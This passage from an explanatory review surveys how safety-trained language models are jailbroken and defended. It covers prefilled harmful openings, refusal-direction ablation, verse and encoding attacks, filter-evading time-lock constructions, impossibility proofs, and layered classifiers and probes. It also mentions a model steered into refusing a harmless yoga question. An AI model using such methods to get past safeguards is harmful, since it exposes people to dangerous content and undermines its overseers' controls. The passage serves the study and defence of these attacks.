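A simple calculation shows why this could be enough to pass a safety test. Let *h* be a harmful answer to a prompt *x*, with *h₁* as its first token. Suppose that training makes this first token impossible but leaves the rest of the answer certain once the first token is there:

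*P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁) = 0 × 1 = 0*

In an ordinary test, this model never gives the harmful answer. But if something supplies the first token of that answer, the model will write the rest.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals start with the refusal, and wouldn't naturally write half of a harmful answer before declining to continue. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because it scores answers that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises the text that would follow one.

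They tested the idea on Llama-2-7B-Chat by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer. The model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% when given 40. They then trained it further on 256 harmful requests, using artificial answers that start out harmful and switch to a refusal, and the two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. The model also became more resistant to two attacks that do not supply any of the answer. The success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and that of repeated sampling under unusual settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's general usefulness declined only slightly.

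This is good evidence that shallow training was one reason these attacks worked, but it cannot be the only one, since suffixes still succeeded almost a fifth of the time. Qi's team did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the new training, and warned that such attacks might get past it.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no explanation, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons, according to the same paper. This makes it less likely that their safety depends on one stock phrase, but a model could vary its opening words and still have no safeguard later in the answer.

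The training method also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* trained some Llama-3.1-8B models on refusals that opened with a stock sentence and others on explanations alone. The stock sentence made the first token of the answer more predictable, while the responses of models trained without it depended on more of the meaningful words in the request. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in planned stages and measured how strongly the training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training, and the models also resisted supplied openings better. Shallowness therefore seems to result from common training practices that developers can at least partly correct.

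Some effects of safety training seem to persist beyond the first words of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers, and read the model's internal state at that point. This state differed clearly between harmful and harmless answers, and the difference became clearer as the answer got longer. It was much less clear at the ordinary words of the answer. The model thus still has information about the harm deep into an answer, but this information has little effect on what it writes.

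### A direction for refusal

The second account concerns the internal state itself. While a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which can be thought of as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these points for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

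*r = average for harmful instructions − average for harmless instructions*

The result, *r*, is a direction in the space. They calculated it at several places in the model and kept the version that affected refusal the most and everything else the least.

If refusal depends on this direction, removing it should stop the model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. Both happened in all 13 open models the team tested, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights). With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction left most other abilities almost unchanged. The team could also make the removal permanent, for less than $5 of computing in a model with 70 billion parameters. This changes the weights, so it is not a jailbreak, but it suggests that refusal can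 depend on a small part of the model.

The account may also explain some real jailbreaks. Adding an adversarial suffix to harmful instructions moved the model's internal state away from the refusal direction and made it resemble the state for harmless instructions. The parts of the model that contribute most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. This analysis covers only one adversarial suffix, in the smallest of the 13 models.

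Some of Arditi and colleagues' own results do not fit the idea that refusal works like a simple on-off switch. The altered Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests on a standard test with its usual system prompt, compared with 62.9% without it. The content of the prompt did not fully explain the difference. They also caution that their findings may not apply to the leading commercial models, and that the direction might represent something like "danger" instead of refusal.

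Later research confirmed that such directions exist but found a more complicated structure. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) calculated a refusal direction in six open models and used it to sort new requests. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 97% of the time. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals and found a different direction for each. Pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, but removing directions left other components of refusal in place. The paper concludes that refusals share a common core, with additional features that shape the style of each kind. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal.

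*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separates recognising harm from refusing. They found one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and another for refusal, at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction but leave the harmfulness direction intact, so the model answers a request that its internal state still represents as harmful. This fits the finding of *Any-Depth Alignment* about harmful answers, and it means a system that reads the internal state could catch some jailbreaks that trained refusal misses.

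A required answer format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are less likely to refuse questions about dangerous subjects when they must answer with a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test. A one-letter answer leaves no room for the usual words of a refusal, so this too looks like a case of competing objectives.

### Whether larger models resist better

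Zico Kolter, one of the researchers behind a well-known 2023 method for finding adversarial suffixes, thinks robustness does not come with scale. *Jailbroken* gives two reasons to expect this. Training a bigger model towards the same conflicting aims does not remove the conflict, and a bigger model understands more kinds of input, all of which safety training has to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo was largely immune to Base64 attacks because it couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its responses were too confused to classify. The more capable GPT-4 could read Base64 and was vulnerable. However, greater scale came with better resistance to some other attacks. The most successful role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% for GPT-4.

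The poetry study allows a more recent comparison because it includes models of different sizes from the same companies. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to the 1,200 benchmark requests in prose and in verse.

| Model | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.82 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.16 | 3.73 |
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 6.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.88 | 23.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82 | 8.94 |
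| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.67 | 64.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.15 | 66.73 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.80 | 64.72 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 5.29 | 39.04 |

In the GPT-5 family, the larger models gave more unsafe answers to harmful requests written in verse. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not understand the metaphors well enough to find the harmful request, or may refuse whatever looks strange. If so, the smallest model's good result is weak evidence of good safety training. But the larger of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models gave far fewer unsafe answers than the smaller one, and size made almost no difference among the Gemini models.

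A model's developer predicted its robustness better than the model's size did. This supports Kolter's view as far as scale alone is concerned. It also suggests that developers can make models considerably more robust by other means, although the study could not identify what the more successful companies had done differently.

### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI trains its models to consider a written safety policy in that reasoning. In principle, this should help with both causes. A model that works out what the user is requesting depends less on the wording, and it has a chance to detect a conflict between an instruction and the policy before it starts to answer.

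The evidence is mixed. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in this way, gave unsafe answers to 6.14% of the verse requests and to two of the 20 hand-written poems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well on the verse requests, at 5.45%, but worse on the hand-written poems, with seven unsafe answers. The two models differ in many other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of reasoning about a policy. The closest thing to a direct comparison is between Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 gave unsafe answers to 64.72% of the verse requests and Kimi K2 Thinking to 39.04%, but each gave unsafe answers to 15 of the 20 hand-written poems. Reasoning may therefore help against requests rewritten by a program and do little against more carefully written ones, but this is one pair of models, and 20 poems are a small sample.

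Reasoning may also create an opening for attackers. Galisai and colleagues cite research in which structured, multi-step tasks made jailbreaks more successful, apparently by drawing the model into completing the task. Their rewritten requests, which all contain such a task, got unsafe answers from OpenAI's models about 42% of the time, compared with 8.71% for verse in the earlier study. The two studies used different sets of models and judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, good resistance to verse evidently did not guarantee good resistance to other unfamiliar styles. Reasoning about a policy helps only if the model recognises that the policy applies, which is harder when a request looks like an exercise in interpretation.

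## Whether a complete defence is possible

Experiments can only test attacks that someone has thought of, so a model that resists all of them may still fail against a new one. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that some successful attack must always exist. Refusing every request is a complete defence, so the interesting proofs concern systems that have to stay useful. Each proof adds its own assumptions about the model, the safeguard or the attacker.

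### A bad part that a prompt can strengthen

A model learns from many kinds of writing, some of it abusive or dangerous. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, represent the result as a mixture of a badly behaved part, *P₋*, and a well-behaved part, *P₊*:

*P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊*

The number *α* is the weight of the bad part before anyone has written a prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt then changes the weights. If the bad part was likelier than the good part to produce the text so far, the model will continue more in the manner of the bad part. For a prompt *s*,

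*odds of the bad part after s = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)*

Suppose the bad part starts with a weight *α* of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad part as under the good one. Each sentence then doubles the odds in favour of the bad part. Its weight is about one in a thousand after ten sentences, 51% after 20, and 99.9% after 30. If better training made *α* another million times smaller, the attacker would need only 20 more sentences, because the required length grows with the logarithm of 1/*α*.

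Wolf and colleagues prove that for any *α* above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad part. They assume that the bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt. They also assume that the two parts stay different enough that each further sentence from the bad part raises its odds, on average by at least a fixed factor. If the parts became more alike as the text grew longer, an attack might need far more text or never succeed.

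Under similar assumptions, some common precautions lengthen the attack without preventing it. If a system prompt encourages good behaviour, the attack length that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. If the developer generates 1,024 answers and releases only the best-behaved one, the attack in the example above needs just ten more sentences. Conversation helps the defender a little more, because each refusal becomes part of the text and raises the odds of the good part, and the user has to write enough to outweigh it.

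The team tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. They gave text written by the copy to the original model, which began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. A second test, on hostility to immigration, gave similar results. Both tests concern attitudes, which a model can express without any special knowledge.

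The theorem applies to training that weakens a behaviour but does not remove it. It also assumes that nothing intervenes in the model's internal state while it writes, and that prompts can be as long as the attack requires. It does not cover classifiers that block the prompt or the answer, or whether the answer is accurate, since the theory scores each sentence only for the behaviour it shows. A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent might therefore become willing to explain it but be unable to give useful instructions.

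### Finding a prompt that exists

Even where the theorem holds, a working prompt may be too hard for anyone to find. Similarly, encryption is not considered broken just because every encrypted message has a key that opens it. An attacker can in principle try every possible key, but for a 128-bit key, a machine testing a trillion keys per second would need about five billion billion years on average.

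Jailbreaks are probably much easier to find than cryptographic keys. A wrong key usually reveals nothing about the right one, whereas a failed jailbreak may produce a partly helpful answer, and the attacker can keep whatever seemed to work. Automated searches find adversarial suffixes this way. Attackers can also share a successful prompt, so others can use it without repeating the search, at least until the developer blocks it.

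Wolf and colleagues also address how an attacker could find the prompt. With one further assumption, they prove that most sufficiently long texts drawn from the bad part will work, so an attacker with access to that part would hardly need to search. Their experiment suggests that texts drawn from an imitation of the bad part can work too. A rude imitation is easy to make, but an attacker whose imitation already wrote accurate weapons instructions would have little reason to attack another model. An imitation that wrote less accurate instructions might still supply the right tone, but the experiment did not test this.

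None of the proofs establishes a minimum for the work needed to find a jailbreak, so the argument from encryption does not show that any particular model is safe. The argument does imply that proving jailbreaks exist is no substitute for measuring how much work real attacks take.

### Counting the harmful answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) base their argument in *Mission Impossible* on the number of answers a model could give. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a bomb, and a query, the words that ask for it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. For a harmful concept, some possible answers are harmful and others, including refusals, are safe, and the model spreads its probability over all of them. A jailbreak is a query that raises the combined probability of the harmful answers to a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1%, an attacker whose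 query just reaches it can expect one harmful answer in about 100 attempts.

Su and colleagues first argue that a pretrained model that imitates its training text well overall will also imitate the harmful portion, unless that portion is very small. If 1% of the prompts behind the text concern harmful subjects, the guaranteed upper limit on the model's error is 100 times higher for those prompts than for prompts in general. They then assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but still possible. They cite experiments in which researchers obtained harmful answers from safety-trained models just by changing the settings for choosing each token.

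The last assumption is that the attacker can shift the model's probabilities by up to some distance *ε* towards the harmful answers. A small shift might be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, 300 of them harmful. If the probability were divided among them at random, the harmful ones would together receive about 30%, far above a threshold of 1%. Only a small fraction of the possible divisions keep the harmful answers below that threshold, and a model that is just below it needs only a small shift to cross it.

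The theorem puts a lower limit on the chance that the attacker can jailbreak a model drawn at random from those that training might produce:

*chance of a jailbreak ≥ 1 − K × (1 − Φ)*

*Φ* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with *ε* and with the share of harmful answers. *K* measures how strongly training concentrates models in the safest region, compared with a random division of probability. If *Φ* is 0.999 and *K* is 1, the chance is at least 99.9%. If *K* is 1,000, the formula gives a lower limit of zero, which is true of any model and therefore uninformative. Safety training is meant to make *K* large. How much the theorem proves therefore depends on how well safety training works, which was the point in dispute. Its heading nevertheless describes jailbreaks as unavoidable.

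The theorem also assumes that the attacker can find a query that produces the required shift, so it doesn't show that such queries can be found with little effort. The framework doesn't cover conversations of several turns. It also assumes that harmful answers survive training, which would be false if developers could keep them out of a model entirely.

Su and colleagues used the theory to improve training. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version, which also helps preserve harmful answers. So for harmful prompts, they changed the penalty to keep the model close to how the earlier version responds when the prompt is prefixed with an instruction to follow ethical standards. The average success rate of direct requests and ten kinds of attack fell from 42.0% with standard training to 37.0% on one benchmark, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. Even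 if jailbreaks cannot be eliminated under these assumptions, developers can make them rarer.

### Filters weaker than the model

A company might accept that its model has weaknesses and rely on a separate filter to catch dangerous prompts. Such filters have to be fast and cheap to run because they check a great deal of traffic. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that if the model can do much more computation than the filter, an attacker can hide a request in a form that the model has enough computation to recover but the filter does not.

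The hiding place is a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but slow to solve. The standard puzzle gives the solver two numbers, *r* and *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. The solver has to square *r* again and again, *t* times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

*solution = r^(2^t) mod n*

Take *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10. The slow way takes ten squarings and gives 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and so can replace the exponent 2¹⁰, or 1,024, with 4, its remainder after division by 6 × 10. Since 2⁴ is also 16, the maker gets the answer in two squarings. Cryptographers believe that when the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody can find the shortcut without knowing them, and that using more computers in parallel does not help.

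A long puzzle would look suspicious in a prompt, so the construction hides it in ordinary wording. A program that imitates innocent users chooses its words using random numbers. The attacker replaces these numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted request, which look just as random, so the program writes a prompt that seems as innocent as any other. The model in the proof can recover the numbers from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and obey it. The filter does not have enough time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

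Here the attack is easy to produce, so the objection that it would be hard to find has little force. The argument's weak point is the model, which Ball and colleagues built specially for the proof. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million by exploiting a seemingly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, adds that an outside body's filter should work for every model, so a single model that defeats it is enough for the proof.

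That argument is persuasive for a regulator who must supervise models without seeing inside them, but a company protects a particular model that it can inspect. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the result as applying to any filter-based system, which is broader than the theorem. Ball and colleagues prove that some models cannot be adequately protected by any much weaker filter, but they do not prove that every model behind a weaker filter is vulnerable in this way.

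The theorem also requires the filter to be much weaker than the model. In the usual form of the cryptographic assumption, anyone limited to about *t^ε* steps, for some *ε* between 0 and 1, cannot solve a puzzle that takes *t* steps. If *t* is a million and *ε* is one half, the limit is a thousand steps. The theorem therefore rules out very weak filters in the worst case, but leaves open how well a filter with a tenth or a half of the model's resources would do. It does not support the 2026 paper's conclusion that companies must spend at least as much on safety as on capability.

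The experiments in the 2026 paper support a more modest claim. The researchers sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to two small filters, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Llama Guard let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. Llama Guard, with 8 billion parameters, was larger than two of the three models it protected, so these failures do not depend on the filter being weaker than the model. When the researchers encoded the prompts, Llama Guard let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding. This result is closer to the theory, because the filter did not decode prompts that a capable model can decode. Quanta Magazine reports that a related attack by Fairoze and colleagues obtained forbidden information from Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The attack used an encoding that the safeguards failed to decode, and it needed no real cryptography.

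Checking answers is easier in one respect, because a user who wants plain instructions needs an answer that a filter can read too. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They prove that even a filter more powerful than the model can fail when harm becomes apparent only through later events or long computation. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. A user may also ask for the answer in a secret code. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if the model can apply any code and the filter cannot tell which codes the user knows, every harmless-looking text might be an encoded forbidden one, so the filter would have to block everything or nothing. Their proof assumes that nothing blocks the encoding instructions before they reach the model.

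Neither of Ball and colleagues' theorems covers filters that can read the model's internal state, as Anthropic's probes do. In principle, a probe could detect a harmful request after the model had decoded it, without repeating the decoding. The paper's original title makes the philosophical claim that intelligence and judgment belong together, and the researchers argue that a filter as capable as the model would raise the question of who checks the filter. But a company can use a second copy of the model as a judge and test the two separately. This costs more, and the judge may make its own mistakes, but the theorem about prompts does not rule it out.

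### Rewriting dangerous prompts

Some defences rewrite a dangerous prompt instead of blocking it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that no rewriter can simultaneously leave every safe prompt unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every output safe. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

In a simplified case, each prompt is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how dangerous its output is, and only prompts below 0.5 count as safe. The rewriter leaves safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Since similar prompts must get similar rewrites, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is unsafe.

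In this example the failure is slight. A rewriter could turn every number above 0.5 into exactly 0.5, so nothing worse than a borderline output would get through. A developer who set the limit a little below the level of real danger would lose nothing important. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that some prompts remain clearly unsafe after rewriting, but only where danger rises steeply enough compared with the rewriter's ability to reduce it.

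The proof treats prompts as points in a continuous space, whereas real prompts consist of separate tokens. A related result that doesn't assume continuity shows that a rewriter that makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn different prompts into the same one, and so lose information. This makes the model less useful, but it is hardly a security failure if the lost information was a request for bomb-making instructions. The main theorems also leave out most of the safeguards around a commercial model. Bhatt and colleagues list safety training, output filters, human review and classifiers that simply reject a prompt among the exclusions.

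### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

The broadest conclusion is that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof of this by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* compares the guardrails to mathematical axioms. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

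Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a later version of Gödel's theorem that concerns the length of computer programs. The guardrails block infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text. The argument uses statements of the form "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*", where *x* is a blocked prompt and *n* is a large number. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and they can output only finitely many prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

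A program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some *x*, and then output that *x*. The program has to contain the number *n*, but even a million takes only 20 binary digits to write, so for large *n* the whole program is much shorter than *n*. If it found a proof, it would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program that short can output. A reliable checker can therefore never accept such a proof, although the statement is often true.

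The theorem does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will get past any guardrails. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that print a prompt the guardrails already block. A checker can recognise a request for a bomb without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. The chatbot that refuses everything is a counterexample. The theorem applies to it because it blocks infinitely many prompts, yet no prompt gets past it. The argument would need another premise connecting what a checker cannot prove with what it fails to block.

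Real models accept prompts of limited length, so a complete list could in principle classify every possible prompt. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case, with the same statement about program length and the same gap. His practical observation that nobody could test every prompt that fits is more convincing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Language is also ambiguous. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could be about history, academic cryptography or an actual attack. These are good reasons to expect that any fixed set of rules will miss something, but they come from experience with language and do not depend on Gödel.

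Vassilev limits the claim to systems that contain the information an attacker wants, and notes that the proof does not provide a method of attack. NIST's stated aim is therefore to test and update systems continuously, so that finding new attacks takes more resources than attackers have.

### Programs that no checker can clear

The limits on checking are better established when the output is a computer program. Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) concludes that no guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A finite blacklist cannot even block all the dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many.

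Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the example, a program checks the even numbers in turn and does something forbidden if it finds an exception. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A gatekeeper could run the program for a million steps and see nothing wrong, but still could not certify it as safe. If a program does eventually take a forbidden action, however, watching it for long enough will reveal that it is unsafe.

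Real computers have limited memory and real programs have limited time, so these theorems do not strictly apply to them. When programs have a time limit, a gatekeeper can settle every case by running the program, but Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must use almost the whole limit on some programs. These difficult cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. They matter mainly because an attacker might write them on purpose.

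A checker can also reject every program it cannot verify as safe. It will then reject some safe programs, but it need not admit any dangerous ones. Rice's theorem rules out a checker with no missed dangers and no false alarms, but a developer can still accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Anthropic makes this trade with its safety margin. How far a company can take it depends on how many refusals its customers will tolerate.

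### Safeguards outside the proofs

The proofs are a good reason not to promise that a useful model behind a fixed set of checks will never fail. They do not show that every deployed model has a jailbreak that someone has the resources to find, and they give no estimate of how often attacks will succeed. Several practical measures also avoid the proofs' assumptions.

One possible defence is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, or never to teach it. The arguments of Su and Vassilev both depend on the harmful information being in the system, and a prompt cannot retrieve what a model neither knows nor can work out. But a capable model may reconstruct missing information from related facts or look it up with a search tool. Some dangerous knowledge is also too useful to remove. For example, a model that can repair software flaws also knows a good deal about how to exploit them.

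A company can also limit access by reserving its most dangerous capabilities for users it has checked. None of the theorems applies to an attacker who cannot send the model a prompt. Restricting access does not stop an approved user who turns out to be malicious, or a thief who steals an approved account, but it reduces the number of people who can search for a jailbreak, and each of them has more to lose if the company notices.

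Reviewing conversations after the fact removes the time pressure that makes filters weak. A time-lock puzzle hides a request only from a filter that lacks the time to solve it, and a company that stores its traffic can later spend as much computation on a suspicious conversation as the model did. The company cannot take back an answer that someone has already read, but it can close the account and fix the weakness, perhaps before an attacker who needs answers to dozens of questions has all of them.

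## Layers of protection around the model

Because any single safeguard can fail, companies combine several so that an attack has to get past all of them. Security engineers call this defence in depth. For Fable 5, Anthropic combines access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes similar combinations at other leading companies.

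### From written rules to blocked answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds its classifiers. Anthropic starts with a constitution, here a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training then writes requests on every subject in the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. The team creates variations of these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and has a model invent further attacks. The team also adds ordinary harmless requests so that the classifiers learn not to flag them.

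Developers train two classifiers, themselves language models, on this material. The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The input classifier also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer might get past the output classifier. When a new danger appears, developers can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

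The prototype that withstood more than 180 testers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too restrictive to use as a product. A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts and reports that 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

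The prompts all concerned ten questions about chemical weapons, and the researchers had discarded any that failed even against a model without safety training, so 86% is not the success rate of jailbreaks in general. The fall to 4.4% is still large, but it measures resistance to a fixed collection of attacks. People who could adapt their attacks did better. In a public trial in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels after five days, according to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025).

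### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also get the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that an output classifier that saw only the answer would find nothing wrong with it.

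Attacks that require a model to decode and disguise text also make it worse at answering the actual question. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in plain language, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the new one. A serious weakness was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in reasonable detail. The new design's rate was about half that of the older one, although a count of two is too small for a precise comparison. The new design also needed 50% more computation.

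To reduce the compute required, the team put a less compute-intensive classifier in front. It checks every exchange and passes about 10% to a more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so developers can make that stage very sensitive without annoying users. Together with other improvements, this cut the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4.

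### Probes inside the model

The cheapest first stage is a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal signals. As the model processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers, *x₁* to *xₙ*. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b*

Training on labelled examples sets the weights and the constant *b* so that harmful exchanges get high scores. The model already computes the numbers the probe uses, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A single odd word could produce a high score by chance, so they train the probe on averages over 16 tokens.

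In the finished system, a probe monitors all exchanges and refers about 5.5% of them to a classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. This uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that reads requests and answers together. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, but no universal jailbreak.

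In a month-long background trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but that figure came from a different system with different rules. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073%, and the two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. The probe therefore mainly reduces computation and probably improves robustness, but there is little evidence that it reduces false alarms.

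*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from defensive work and even from ordinary programming. Long prompts were particularly difficult because averaging the scores of all the tokens can hide a few suspicious ones. If 100 suspicious tokens each score 1 and the other 9,900 score 0, the average is only 0.01. The researchers therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or passages.

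The best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy improved further when the system relied on the probe for very high and very low scores and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for the defence they face. Probes, like safety-trained models, learn from examples, so they can also fail on inputs that differ from those examples.

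### When several filters fail together

Suppose a system has three filters, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, meaning that getting past one filter makes an attack no more likely to get past the others, the share of attacks that succeed is

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%*

If the same tricks get past all three, however, the second and third filters add nothing, and 10% of attacks succeed. Even a small overlap lets many more attacks through. Suppose that 1% of attacks use a trick that gets past every filter, and that each filter's other misses are independent. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but about 1.1% of attacks now succeed, more than ten times as many as with full independence. Almost all of these use the shared trick, so improving the filters against other attacks would hardly help.

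In practice, layers add protection. Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of their human testers' prompts on different versions of the system. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, 14% with safety training, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% when an output classifier was added as well. The 16% figure is low because many testers had changed the questions so much that the answers contained little harmful detail. Without a figure for the output classifier alone, the results cannot show how independent the failures were.

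Comparing the mistakes of different filters gives better evidence of how independent the filters are. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated on jailbreak attempts than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though all had learned from the same kind of examples. So a company may gain more from adding a different kind of filter than from adding another copy of a good one.

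Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defences. No single defence was best against every attack, but some combinations of defences at different stages greatly reduced successful attacks while leaving the models almost as useful. The study covers only single-prompt attacks, so it leaves out attacks that escalate gradually over several prompts.

Layers can also fail because of ordinary software errors. During Anthropic's exercise with human testers, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the company discovered a bug. The output classifier had worked correctly, but the system was sending users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

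### The arithmetic of false alarms

Nearly all requests to a chatbot are harmless, so even a very accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of ten million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

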